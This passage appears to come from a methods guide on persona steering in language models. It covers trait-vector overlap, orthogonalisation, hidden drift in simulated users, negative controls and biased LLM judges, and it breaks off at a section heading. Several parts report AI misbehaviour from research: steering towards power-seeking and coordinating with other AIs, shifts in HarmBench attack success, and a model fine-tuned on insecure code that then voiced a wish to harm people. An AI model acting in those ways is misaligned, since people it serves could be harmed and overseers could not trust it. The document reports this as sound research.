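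Two directions with low cosine similarity can still have overlapping effects on behaviour. Cosine similarity compares the directions at one layer, and later layers can turn perpendicular inputs into the same behaviour. For example, one direction might make a model avoid conflict and another might make it defer to experts, and either could lead it to agree with a doctor who is wrong.

Results from Ogasawara and colleagues illustrate the point. They steered Llama 2 7B for wealth-seeking together with a second trait, and measured how much the wealth-seeking score varied as they changed the strength of the second vector:

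| Second trait | Cosine similarity to wealth-seeking | Variation in wealth-seeking score |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking power | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Accepting correction | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.03 | 0.57 |

Although the last vector is almost perpendicular to the wealth-seeking vector, it changed the score nearly three-quarters as much as the power-seeking vector did. Cosine similarity can help researchers choose which columns to include in the cross-effect table, but they still need to measure the effects.

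### Removing the overlap

Orthogonalisation removes from one vector its component along another. If *w* is the warmth vector and *s* the sycophancy vector, the adjusted warmth vector is

*w*⊥ = *w* − ((*w* · *s*) ÷ (*s* · *s*)) *s*

The adjusted vector is at right angles to *s*, so adding it no longer moves the activations along the sycophancy direction. The adjustment also weakens the manipulation. If the original warmth and sycophancy vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of *r*, the adjusted vector moves the activations 1 − *r*² times as far along the original warmth direction. That is 64% as far when *r* is 0.6 and 24% when *r* is 0.87. A larger dose can restore the original movement along the warmth direction, but it also amplifies everything else in the vector.

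Bhandari, Fay and colleagues found this trade-off when they made all five trait directions perpendicular, which reduced the overlaps but substantially weakened the steering. They suspect that traits share some of the meaning a model needs to write coherently, and that removing it pushes the activations outside their normal range. They chose to orthogonalise only pairs with a similarity above 0.5. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) compared partial and full versions of the procedure in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 8B, and also found that the Big Five directions depended substantially on one another.

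Ogasawara and colleagues tried to separate warmth from sycophancy, so that a therapy chatbot could comfort patients without agreeing with everything they said. To keep agreement out of the warmth vector, they had language models write five versions of the same answer to each of 1,000 prompts, from very cold to very warm, with instructions to keep the facts and the degree of agreement fixed. An AI reviewer found no answer at any level of warmth that endorsed a user's mistaken belief.

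They then gave the steered model pairs of answers and recorded how often it preferred the sycophantic or the warm one:

| Steering | Sycophantic answers | Warm answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Warmth up | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Sycophancy down | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| Both, ordinary vectors | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, orthogonalised | 51.5% | 42.0% |

Raising warmth didn't change sycophancy, perhaps because of the careful training texts, although sycophancy was already so high that it had little room to rise. But lowering sycophancy cut warmth by 35 points, almost as much as it cut sycophancy. A cosine can't capture this asymmetry because it gives one number for both directions.

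Orthogonalisation recovered 12 of the 31.5 points of warmth lost under ordinary combined steering, but the model remained colder than without steering. Ogasawara and colleagues explain that the procedure removes only the two vectors' shared linear component. They also found that the average activations for sycophantic answers stayed close to those for cold answers. This closeness doesn't obviously explain the result, because moving away from both should have made the model warmer.

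Orthogonalisation also explains less of the improvement in their results for other traits than it first appears to. Across ten strongly overlapping combinations, the variation caused by the second trait fell from 1.51 to 0.83. But they had also changed how they steered, setting each activation to a chosen level instead of adding a fixed amount. That change alone reduced the variation to 0.98 for whichever trait they steered first and 0.36 for the one they steered second. The clearest benefit of orthogonalisation was that the order of steering no longer mattered.

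Another option is to cancel the side effect with a second vector. In the invented table, the researcher could subtract 0.69 of the sycophancy vector (1.1 ÷ 1.6), which should return sycophancy to its baseline and leave warmth up by 1.6. This assumes that the effects add up, as they did for "inventive" and "nervous", but often they don't. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) report in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* that simple combinations of vectors fail because the vectors interfere with each other. Zeng and colleagues found such interference only between pairs of traits that were both steerable, while traits on which the model already scored high remained stable. Ghasemi and colleagues report that vectors at the same layer can differ in length by a factor of 2.8, so the same multiplier can give different doses. The researcher should therefore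 give any combined vector its own row in the table and measure every trait again.

### Side effects on safety behaviour

A persona can also change how readily a model helps with dangerous requests. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, studied a technique in which developers add a trait's vector while fine-tuning a model on examples of that trait. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training has less reason to build it into the weights, and the developers remove the vector afterwards. For hallucination (making up facts), the technique changed the model's refusals far more than the trait itself. Attack success here is the share of harmful requests in the HarmBench test that the model fulfilled:

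| Model | Attack success without the vector | Attack success at the highest dose | Hallucination score at the highest dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The change made the models safer, but it would still confound an experiment on hallucination. The usual checks for damage would have missed this change because general knowledge and coherence stayed almost the same. The vector may have worked mainly by preventing harm from the training data. Without the vector, the Llama model fulfilled 61% of harmful requests after training on hallucination examples, but only 8% after training on sycophancy examples. Each result comes from a single training run.

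The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, and their direction varied between safety tests. In the larger Qwen model, attack success on HarmBench was 48% both before and after steering. The score on a second test of harmful compliance fell from 67% to 61%, while unsafe answers on a third rose from 42% to 59%. A researcher who ran only one of these tests could have reported that sycophancy steering had no effect on safety, made the model safer or made it less safe.

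Overlapping directions can even have opposite effects on safety. When Feng, Zhao and colleagues steered Qwen 2.5 7B, attack success on a similar test rose from 25.3% to 29.1% with the "careless" vector but fell to 21.1% with the "nervous" vector, although the two vectors had a similarity of 0.60. These shifts are small, but they are a reason not to infer one trait's side effects from another's.

Kinder personas don't reliably make models fairer. In *The Illusion of Debiasing*, Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) prompted three models to be high or low in each of six traits, then asked them questions about texts. The correct answer was always that the text didn't give enough information. On a scale from −100 to 100, where positive scores mean stereotyped errors, GPT-4o mini without a persona scored 0 for gender and race but 70 for physical appearance. Biases like the one for physical appearance persisted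 across the twelve personas and often grew.

### Trait correlations in prompted personas

Feng, Fang and Evans also tested whether prompted traits move together as they do in people. They used HEXACO, a personality model with six dimensions: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. They gave each model many combinations of high, low and unspecified traits, had it fill in a 100-item questionnaire, and correlated every trait with every other. They calculated the same correlations for 500 people from five countries and regions, and compared the results.

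The human groups' tables correlated with one another at 0.56, roughly the best a model could be expected to achieve. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 0.43, so its traits were related to one another partly as they are in people. Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.06, even though it followed most of the individual trait instructions.

They then calculated the same ratio as in the cross-effect table, dividing each off-target change by the target change. They compared it with the corresponding slope among 25,914 people, which gives the expected difference in one trait between people who differ by one point in another. The average gap between the model's ratio and the human slope was:

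| Model | Prompts to lower a trait | Prompts to raise a trait |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.87 |

When a prompt raised the target trait by one point in GPT-4o mini, each other trait typically ended up about 0.7 points from the level expected from human data. Ceiling effects may explain some of the difference between the columns, because a trait already near the top of its scale can rise only slightly, and dividing by that small change inflates the ratio. The scores are also self-reports, which may not match the models' behaviour.

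### Why traits move together

One explanation is that the model infers a whole character from a single cue. Marks and colleagues propose that training a model on a response makes it more like a character who would give that response. This would explain why a model trained on insecure code produced answers expressing a desire to harm people, since someone who plants security flaws is probably malicious. It would also explain why a model trained to use archaic bird names gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century.

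If this account is right, changing what the cue implies should change the side effects. Marks and colleagues describe a test in which researchers trained a model on the same insecure code but had the user explicitly ask for it. The model did not become broadly malicious, because writing the code was now a sign of obedience. The warm assistant may be sycophantic for a similar reason, if the model infers a character who will do anything to spare people's feelings. The researcher could test this by describing the assistant as frank about facts in both the warm and the neutral prompt, then checking whether the gap in sycophancy between them shrinks.

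A different explanation is that many personas move the model away from its default assistant persona. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three models to play 275 roles, computed an activation vector for each role, and looked for the direction along which these vectors varied most. In all three models, bards, ghosts and tricksters lay towards one end, and reviewers, analysts and consultants lay towards the other, more assistant-like end. The model's default persona was almost at the assistant-like extreme of this direction, but nearer the middle of the nine directions with the next most variation.

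When Lu and colleagues repeated the procedure with 240 traits, "calm", "methodical" and "conscientious" fell at one end and "flippant", "bitter" and "mercurial" at the other. Flippancy and bitterness are quite different, but a prompt for either would probably move the model away from its usual persona and weaken the habits that go with it. They defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average across the roles. Steering slightly away from the assistant made models more likely to take on other identities, and steering further often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

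The cross-effect table can help distinguish the two explanations. If the model infers a character from each cue, the off-target changes should depend on what that cue suggests. If the manipulations all shift the model in the same way, the same columns should change in almost every row. The 35-billion-parameter agent showed the second pattern, though the common factor was autonomy. With an open model, a researcher can also measure each condition's average position on the Assistant Axis. If the warm and neutral prompts differ there, some of the warm prompt's effects may come from leaving the default persona. Both explanations could be true, since the model might infer that a character is unlike an assistant.

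### When correlated change belongs to the construct

Some traits should change together. In the human data reported in *ActTraitBench* (2026), extraversion correlated at −0.44 with neuroticism and at 0.39 with conscientiousness. A persona meant to represent a typical person one standard deviation above average in extraversion should therefore be about 0.44 standard deviations below average in neuroticism. Keeping neuroticism at average would make the persona less realistic.

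The same fall in neuroticism is a defect if the researcher wants to know what extraversion does by itself. It is a defect even though more extraverted people tend to be less neurotic, because that correlation comes from comparing different people and doesn't show that making one person more extraverted would make that person less neurotic.

The definition of warmth is enough to judge most changes in the warm assistant's other traits. Patience is part of warmth, so it should rise, and a warmth vector that leaves it unchanged is suspect. Deference and flattery are close to warmth but separate from it, so a rise in either counts against the manipulation.

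The amount of off-target change a researcher accepts should depend on how much it could distort the conclusion. Suppose she thinks that a rise of one standard deviation in sycophancy could add at most three percentage points to the error rate, and she wants sycophancy to account for no more than half a point. She can then accept a rise of about 0.17 standard deviations. The warmth vector in the invented table raises sycophancy by 1.1 standard deviations, far above that limit.

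## Checking choices and attributes that should have stayed the same

A cross-effect table covers only the traits the researcher thought to measure. The warm prompt might also change something that isn't a trait of the assistant, such as the kind of user the model assumes it is talking to. A negative control outcome, which is something the manipulation should not affect, can reveal changes like this. If that outcome changes, the manipulation has probably affected more than the target trait.

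### Choosing a negative control outcome

Epidemiologists use negative control outcomes to check whether two groups were comparable at the start. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes a study of flu vaccination in older people. Vaccinated people went to hospital less often than unvaccinated people during the flu season, but the difference was virtually the same before the season, when there was little flu to prevent. The vaccinated people had probably been healthier all along.

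Marc Lipsitch and two colleagues popularised the term "negative control" in 2010 and gave two conditions for a valid one. The treatment must have no causal effect on the control, and the control must be open to the same biases as the main outcome. In a flu vaccine study, hospital admissions before the flu season meet both conditions, because the vaccine can't reduce them but good general health can. The length of a patient's surname meets only the first condition, so comparing it wouldn't detect differences in health. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) turns the two conditions into practical guidance.

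In a persona experiment, a negative control must be sensitive to the off-target change the researcher suspects. The researcher in the running example might suspect that her warm prompt implies a distressed user. She could copy each conversation up to the end of the user's first message and ask the model whether the user is calm or upset. The assistant's manner can't affect the mood in which the user wrote that message, so the answers should be the same under both prompts. She shouldn't use agreement with users' false beliefs as a negative control, because real warmth might increase it.

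Researchers often don't explain why a negative control should share the main outcome's biases. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, and only 4.3% of those papers gave this explanation.

### Total variation distance

Total variation distance measures how far apart two sets of answers are. If *P*(*z*) and *Q*(*z*) are the shares of answers that choose option *z* under the two prompts, the distance is

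TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*z*) − *Q*(*z*)|

where the sum covers every option. Suppose the model judges the user to be calm 80% of the time under the neutral prompt and 50% under the warm one. The share of "calm" answers differs by 0.30, and so does the share of "upset" answers, so the distance is ½ × (0.30 + 0.30) = 0.30. This is the smallest share of answers that would have to change to make the two sets match. A distance of 0 means that the sets are identical, and 1 means that they have no answer in common.

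The distance can't be negative, so random errors don't cancel out. Suppose a model chooses each of two options half the time under both prompts, which makes the true distance zero. The measured distance would still average:

| Answers per prompt | Average measured distance |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 |

The researcher can estimate how much results differ through sampling noise alone by running the neutral prompt twice and measuring the distance between the two runs. With an open model, she can avoid this noise by reading the exact probability of each option instead of sampling answers.

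### Treatments that change the simulated person

*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) reports this kind of change in the pricing experiment described earlier, in which a model playing a shopper treated a higher price as a sign that other prices had risen too. The model, GPT-4o mini, considered 40 grocery products at prices from zero to twice the usual level. It even treated a higher price as a sign that the product was further from its expiry date, although changing one price at random can't affect that date. When Gui and Toubia surveyed about 1,000 people about the same products, demand fell steadily as prices rose, without the initial rise seen with the model.

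Gui and Toubia blame ambiguity in the prompt. "The product is priced at $8" could mean that an experimenter set the price or that the shopper happened to find it at that price. In an ordinary shop, a high price is a clue to the product's quality and to prices elsewhere. Models are trained mostly on text about ordinary situations, so they tend to answer as if the price were such a clue.

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, extend the argument to the simulated person. (Victoria Lin, the first author, did not write *From Prompts to Constructs*.) In their example, a model plays a 30-year-old man talking to one of two health coaches. If the coach uses technical language, the model may start to play a serious athlete, because athletes are more likely to have such conversations. If the coach speaks in general terms, the model may play someone less active. They call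 this change in the simulated person user drift.

Let *a* be the treatment, here the choice of coach, and *Y* the outcome, such as satisfaction. *L* stands for the attributes stated in the persona, and *x* for a complete person who fits them. A real randomised experiment measures

E[*Y*(*a*) | *L*] = Σ E[*Y* | *a*, *x*, *L*] × *P*(*x* | *L*)

whereas a simulated one measures

E[*Y* | *a*, *L*] = Σ E[*Y* | *a*, *x*, *L*] × *P*(*x* | *a*, *L*)

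Lin and colleagues write these expressions with integrals, but the point is the same with sums over a list of possible people. The expressions differ only in the last term, which describes the mix of people. In a real experiment, this mix is the same whichever coach people get, but in a simulation it can depend on the coach.

This difference can create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose athletes rate any coach 8 out of 10 and inactive people rate any coach 6, so the choice of coach makes no difference. If the model plays an athlete 80% of the time with the technical coach, the average rating is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6. If it does so 30% of the time with the other coach, the average is 6.6. The technical coach therefore appears to be one point better.

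### Detecting and reducing user drift

Lin and colleagues tested for drift in six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Gemini and GPT-OSS families. In a survey experiment, simulated people read a statement for or against making border security a priority, then said how much priority the government should give to reducing illegal immigration. In two other experiments, a chatbot praised or disparaged a book or film, and the simulated people said how likely they were to read or watch it.

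The negative controls included race, citizenship, political party and ideology, which do not change when a chatbot praises a film. The researchers asked about these attributes and the main outcome in separate branches of each conversation, so no answer could influence another. The control answers differed substantially between treatments in most combinations of model and experiment.

The survey experiment also used people's views on other priorities, such as dealing with terrorism, as controls, but the terrorism question was a weaker one. One of the leading statements mentioned national security, which might make a real person more worried about terrorism, so a shift in that answer doesn't necessarily mean the model was playing someone else.

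Lin and colleagues then tried to reduce the drift by filling in more of the persona:

1. Run each persona under both treatments and calculate the average total variation distance on the controls.
2. If the distance is above a chosen threshold, ask the simulated people under both treatments about further attributes.
3. For each persona, pool the answers from both treatments and pick one at random.
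4. Add that answer to the persona under both treatments, and start again with new conversations.

Pooling the answers prevents either treatment alone from determining the person's attributes. The researchers added two attributes per round, starting with general demographics and then using ones chosen for the topic, such as whether the person worked in an industry that employs many immigrants.

In the survey experiment, the distance eventually fell, but for several models it first rose while the researchers were adding region, income, education and marital status. It fell once they added religion and the questions about immigration. Adding standard demographics to a persona, as researchers commonly do, can therefore make drift worse. The book and film results were mixed, with clear improvement for Gemma 4 31B but little change for GPT-OSS 20B. The estimated treatment effects also changed over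 the early rounds and then settled, which suggests drift had distorted the original estimates.

Part of the fall in distance could be an artefact of sampling. A detailed persona gives more predictable answers, and predictable answers vary less by chance. Lin and colleagues collected 30 answers per treatment for most models. At that sample size, the noise floor for a two-option question drops from 0.10 to about 0.04 if the split goes from 50–50 to 95–5. The added details may also have stabilised the controls without stabilising everything else. Someone's view of federal spending strongly suggests a political party, so stating that view in the persona would stabilise answers about party even if other attributes kept drifting.

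Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a stable estimate may still be biased, and that each added detail may narrow the simulated population. They did not compare their adjusted effects with effects in real people, so we don't know whether the adjustment made the estimates more accurate.

Gui and Toubia compared simulated purchases with real ones and found that adding details to the persona helps only up to a point. As they expanded it from 14 attributes to 30, the gap between simulated and real purchases shrank and then grew again. When they fixed the competitor's price in a Coca-Cola example, simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola only if its price was no higher than the competitor's. Mentioning the competitor made its price matter far more to them than it does to most real shoppers.

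They recommend telling the model about the experiment instead. Their revised prompt said that the price was random and gave its range. This reduced the average error in every model they tested, by 1% to more than 60%. But the revised prompt also changed the model's role from "a customer" to "an expert in predicting customer behavior", which may explain some of the improvement.

### The neutrality gap

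In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how models answer for a simulated person who has no definite preference. They gave models a persona that liked or disliked risk, then asked questions that had nothing to do with risk, such as whether to choose a vivid tangerine phone case or a muted pewter one at the same price. They also asked separate questions about risky decisions to check that the persona still worked.

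When the prompt gave no colour preference, changing the persona's attitude to risk also changed its choice of colour. This could be realistic, since people who like risk may also like bright colours. Ren and colleagues therefore added a sentence to the prompt saying that the persona strongly preferred muted finishes, strongly preferred vivid ones, or had "no consistent leaning". It would be fine for a persona with no preference to choose the tangerine case 70% of the time rather than half, provided that the figure stayed the same whether or not the persona liked risk.

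Ren and colleagues tested five open models on 477 variations of 40 questions, which they call worlds, and counted a world as shifting if the total variation distance was above 0.15. They calculated the distance from exact probabilities, which avoids sampling noise. Depending on the model, between 0% and 3.6% of worlds shifted with a stated preference, compared with between 37.7% and 76.3% with a statement that there was no preference. They call this difference the neutrality gap. The personas' effect on risky decisions stayed almost the same under the neutral statement, so the models had not simply started to ignore the persona.

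The neutral statement seems to have left the original association in place. Choices shifted substantially both with and without the statement in 1,240 cases, and the two shifts were in the same direction in 1,237 of them.

Because the worlds reused so few questions, Ren and colleagues also tested 160 new ones. The table shows how many of the 40 questions of each kind shifted despite a neutral statement. The personas differed in risk preference for the two colour columns, and in whether they would wait for a larger reward for the other two:

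| Model | Vivid or muted colour | Red or blue | Loud or quiet sound | Horizontal or vertical layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 40 | 3 | 31 | 8 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40 | 0 | 12 | 40 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 40 | 39 | 13 | 38 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 40 | 18 | 35 | 34 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 40 | 33 | 30 | 4 |

Vividness and risk-taking are both kinds of intensity, which may be why answers to every vivid-or-muted question shifted in every model. Intensity can't explain why patience affected the choice between horizontal and vertical layouts. The models also differed so much that a researcher can't rely on someone else's negative controls. For example, a red-or-blue question would have revealed almost everything in Gemma 2 but nothing in OLMo 2.

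Ren and colleagues found that 40.5% to 71.1% of worlds still shifted when they used paraphrases, explicit limits on what the risk preference applied to, or detailed life stories. Telling the model to assume ordinary, understated tastes worked better, but only because it gave the person a preference.

These findings help explain why Lin and colleagues' adjustment often worked. The adjustment filled in definite answers, which models follow well. But if some members of the target population really are indifferent, giving them definite preferences would reduce drift by simulating a different population.

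### Distorted effects and accurate self-reports

Ren and colleagues tested whether a shift in colour preference could distort the results of a study of risk. They had five models choose between a volatile investment fund and a stable one in 60 scenarios. They told the models that the user had no colour preference and that the funds' brochure colours were random. They estimated the persona's effect as the share of volatile choices with the risk-seeking persona minus the share with the cautious one.

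The average effect was 0.950 when the volatile fund had a vivid label and the stable one had a muted label, but 0.695 when the labels were swapped. Swapping these irrelevant labels changed the estimate by 25.5 percentage points, even though the prompt stated that the colours were random. The gap was large for three models and almost zero for the other two.

Using each arrangement half the time balances the labels but doesn't recover the effect measured without them. In four of the five models, the balanced estimate was less than 90% of that effect. It is better to leave such labels out or make them the same for both options.

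Qwen3 32B and Gemma 2 27B correctly reported the user's neutrality at least 97% of the time in the investment experiment, but both still had large gaps. On the 160 new questions, Ren and colleagues asked five models either what preference the prompt stated or which option the user would choose. In 515 of the 800 combinations of model and question, the report was at least 90% accurate but the choice still shifted by more than 0.15. Asking a model whether its persona has a colour preference therefore can't replace giving it colours to choose between.

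### Blocking the model's access to the persona

Ren and colleagues traced the shift to a particular step in the model's processing. Language models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier words as they process later ones. The risk description could have changed how the model represented the "no preference" sentence, or the model could have drawn on the risk description directly while comparing the two options.

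Blocking attention from the options and the final question to the risk description reduced the shift by 72.1% to 87.8%, and the models still reported neutrality correctly. Doing the same for the neutral sentence did not reliably reduce the shift. The risk description therefore has its influence mainly when the model compares the options.

Models also use this route for decisions that should depend on risk. Attention runs through many parallel components called heads. Blocking the 20% of heads that contributed most reduced the average shift from 0.328 to 0.096, but it also cut the persona's effect on risky decisions to 52% of its original size. Blocking all the heads left 3% of that effect. No setting produced both a small shift and a strong target effect in all five models.

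A stated preference, by contrast, favours one option so strongly that risk can't change the choice, even though the model still draws on the risk description. Suppose the persona's attitude to risk moves the log-odds of choosing tangerine (the natural logarithm of the odds) up or down by 2. Starting from even odds, the probability of tangerine is 88% for the risk-seeker and 12% for the cautious persona, a distance of 0.76. If a stated love of vivid colours first adds 8 to the log-odds, the probabilities are 99.995% and 99.75%, a distance of 0.002. The influence of risk would therefore barely show even if it stayed the same, and in the models that Ren and colleagues tested, it also became much weaker. On the vivid-or-muted questions, the persona's attitude to risk shifted the log-odds by 2.95 to 9.85 under the neutral statement, depending on the model, but by only 0.09 to 0.72 under a stated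 preference.

### How much drift is acceptable

A cut-off such as 0.15 is useful for comparing models, but the acceptable shift in a real experiment depends on the outcome. Suppose the model judges the user to be upset in 10% of conversations under the neutral prompt and 30% under the warm one. The researcher can estimate the effect on errors by keeping the neutral prompt and adding a sentence that says the user is upset or calm. If the model makes 5 percentage points more errors for upset users, the shift in its judgements could account for about 0.20 × 5 = 1 of the six extra percentage points.

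Without an estimate like this, the size of the shift is hard to interpret. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) warn in *Negative controls* that a small bias in the control can accompany a large bias in the main outcome. If only one in ten changes in the assumed user shows up in the control, a distance of 0.02 in the control could correspond to a change of 0.20 in the assumed user. A large shift in the control can also accompany little bias in the main outcome. For example, a warm prompt that changes the assistant's favourite colour has an off-target effect, but that effect probably doesn't make the assistant worse at answering factual questions.

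The acceptable shift also shrinks as a simulated study grows, if the researcher is looking for statistically significant differences. Ren and colleagues consider a panel of *n* simulated users choosing between two designs that ought to tie. If each user picks the bolder design with probability 0.5 + *δ*, a 5% significance test will wrongly declare it the winner more often as *n* increases. With *δ* = 0.05, the chance is about 17% for 100 users and 89% for 1,000. To keep it at or below 5%, *δ* can be no larger than

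(1.960 − 1.645) ÷ (2√*n*)

which is about 0.016 for 100 users and 0.0016 for 10,000. Adding users doesn't increase the bias, but it makes the biased result look more certain.

Ren and colleagues calculate that confirming that two conditions differ by no more than 0.015 could require about 8,500 answers in each condition. Their own tests of commercial models used 20 to 30 answers per question, which was enough to detect large shifts but not to rule out small ones.

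### When a stable control means little

Bots and colleagues give three reasons why a negative control may not change even though the main result is biased. The study may have collected too little data, two biases may cancel out, or the bias in the main result may not affect the control. In the book experiment by Lin and colleagues, demographic controls barely changed for some models while the estimated effect kept changing from round to round. Drift may have affected attributes that race and party don't reflect. GPT-OSS 20B also refused many of the control questions, and its answers look stable when it refuses under both treatments.

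A control choice may also stay the same only because the model already picks one option almost every time. Ren and colleagues gave eight models a risk-seeking persona, which increased bold choices of things like wallpaper and notification sounds by 43 percentage points on average. A cautious persona had no detectable effect on the same choices. The baseline persona already preferred "low-risk, safe options", so the models nearly always chose the plain option even without the cautious persona. When the researchers deleted the baseline's two cautious phrases in a test on six open models, the cautious persona reduced vivid colour choices by 10 to 46 points.

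The researcher can guard against this by changing the suspected attribute on purpose. Before relying on the calm-or-upset question, she could state in the prompt that the user is upset and check that the answers change. If they don't, the question can't detect when the model merely assumes that the user is upset. She should also check that the neutral prompt doesn't already produce "calm" nearly every time, because then the answers could move in only one direction. Bots and colleagues advise deciding in advance what will count as no change. To do that, she would need to name the smallest shift that would matter and collect enough answers to detect it.

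## Separating the trait from length, tone and damaged output

In the running example, the warm prompt shortened the model's answers from 180 words to 120. Brevity isn't a trait of the assistant, but it could raise the error rate all the same. So could a change in tone, formality, hedging, refusals or coherence. Each can change the outcome through what the answers contain, and each can also change a trait judge's score while the trait stays the same:

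| Feature | Possible effect on the outcome | Possible effect on a trait judge |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A short answer leaves out a step or a warning | A long answer looks more thorough |
| Tone | A cheerful answer buries the correction | Friendly wording scores as agreement, blunt wording as honesty |
| Formality | Textbook phrasing brings textbook facts with it | Formal wording scores as competence or coldness |
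| Hedging | "It may be Lyon" is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong | Doubt scores as honesty even when the model has no reason for it |
| Refusals | The model skips questions it would have got wrong | A refusal scores as caution |
| Incoherence | Garbled answers count as errors | Rambling scores as anxiety |

Fixing the judge doesn't fix the answers. If short answers really do contain more mistakes, an unbiased judge will still find them.

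### Length and style bias in judges

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested how five judge models respond to length and formatting by giving them pairs of answers with the same content. In some pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other. In others, one answer used markdown formatting and the other was plain prose. An unbiased judge should have called every pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it chose the other. A score of +0.44 could mean that the judge chose the longer answer in 60% of pairs and the shorter one in 16%.

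Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including the same five. They used MT-Bench, a collection of real answers to the same questions by different models, and correlated the difference in length with the judge's verdict. The results look very different:

| Judge | Bias towards longer answers (Soumik) | Bias towards markdown (Soumik) | Correlation of length with verdict (Norman and colleagues) |
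|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 0.004 |

Real answers differ in quality as well as length, so a judge could favour padding in some MT-Bench pairs and penalise it in others, leaving a correlation near zero. Norman and colleagues also limit their finding to the one set of judging instructions they used. Soumik's padded pairs are a better guide for a persona experiment, because a chatty persona adds words without adding much content. The same judges still responded to differences in content, choosing the complete answer over a truncated version of it at least 88% of the time.

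The bias towards markdown was larger for most judges, and people showed little of it. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators preferred the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. A persona that uses more bullet points could therefore score higher with these judges because of its formatting alone.

These judges were choosing the better answer, whereas judges in persona studies score a trait. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, longer answers received somewhat higher sycophancy scores, with a rank correlation of 0.18 across 1,200 answers. The correlation was 0.55 for prompts that applied pressure from authority. Judges may have given answers higher scores because they were longer, or flattery may take more words. In one category the correlation was negative (−0.16) because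 the most sycophantic answers were short and effusive, so a general bias towards length can't explain all of these results.

The bias also depends on the trait. Contreras found that judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. The same judges' ratings of responsiveness correlated at no more than 0.16 with length, formatting or exclamation marks. In *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026), a language-model scoring system did not give written answers higher scores when they were padded with meaningless text, and usually gave them lower scores when text was duplicated.

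The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) describes a test for length bias in a judge and demonstrates it on simulated data with that bias built in. People rate a sample of the answers. For each answer, the researcher subtracts the average human rating from the judge's score, then checks whether the difference grows with length. In the tutorial, length correlated at 0.38 with human scores and 0.56 with the judge's. Each extra 9.5 words (one standard deviation) raised the judge's score by 0.23 points more than the human score. The judge had passed every earlier test of consistency and agreement. Suggested remedies include telling the judge to ignore length and calibrating its scores against human ratings, then repeating the test.

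### Tone as a confound and as part of the trait

Whether a change in tone is a confound depends on how the trait is defined. Honesty concerns whether the model asserts what it has reason to believe. A model can do this politely or rudely, so if an "honest" prompt also makes it blunt, the bluntness is a confound. Friendly wording, however, is part of warmth, so holding it constant would remove part of the trait being studied.

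In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning with disagreeable personas made models safer. A colder tone could have explained this gain, so the researchers measured warmth per token, which also accounts for differences in length. Warmth per token had risen above its original level in every model, so a colder tone couldn't explain the gain.

Sycophancy is harder to separate from tone. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for people who have read or had a conversation with a chatbot, divides the trait into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Excitement, which is largely a matter of tone, correlated with trust in the chatbot at about 0.25, whereas obsequiousness correlated at −0.26 to −0.34 and uncritical agreement at almost zero. Two prompts could therefore raise overall sycophancy by the same amount but have opposite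 effects on trust, depending on which facet they changed.

Scoring tone and substance separately avoids some of this confusion. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 500 simulated conversations, and a judge gives each conversation two scores. One measures sycophancy, such as abandoning a well-supported position because the user insists, and the other measures how accurately the model acknowledges the user's feelings and respects the user's choices. If a user has just been humiliated for saying they believe the earth is flat, a model that comforts them and says the earth is round should do well on both. Pulipaka and colleagues point out that an earlier benchmark counted acknowledging feelings towards sycophancy, so a model could fail it for being kind.

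The researcher in the running example could check her sycophancy judge for this fault with pairs of replies she writes herself. The replies in each pair would have the same sympathetic opening and length, but one would correct the user's mistake and the other would endorse it. If the judge gives both similar scores, it is measuring sympathy.

### The warmth study by Ibrahim and colleagues

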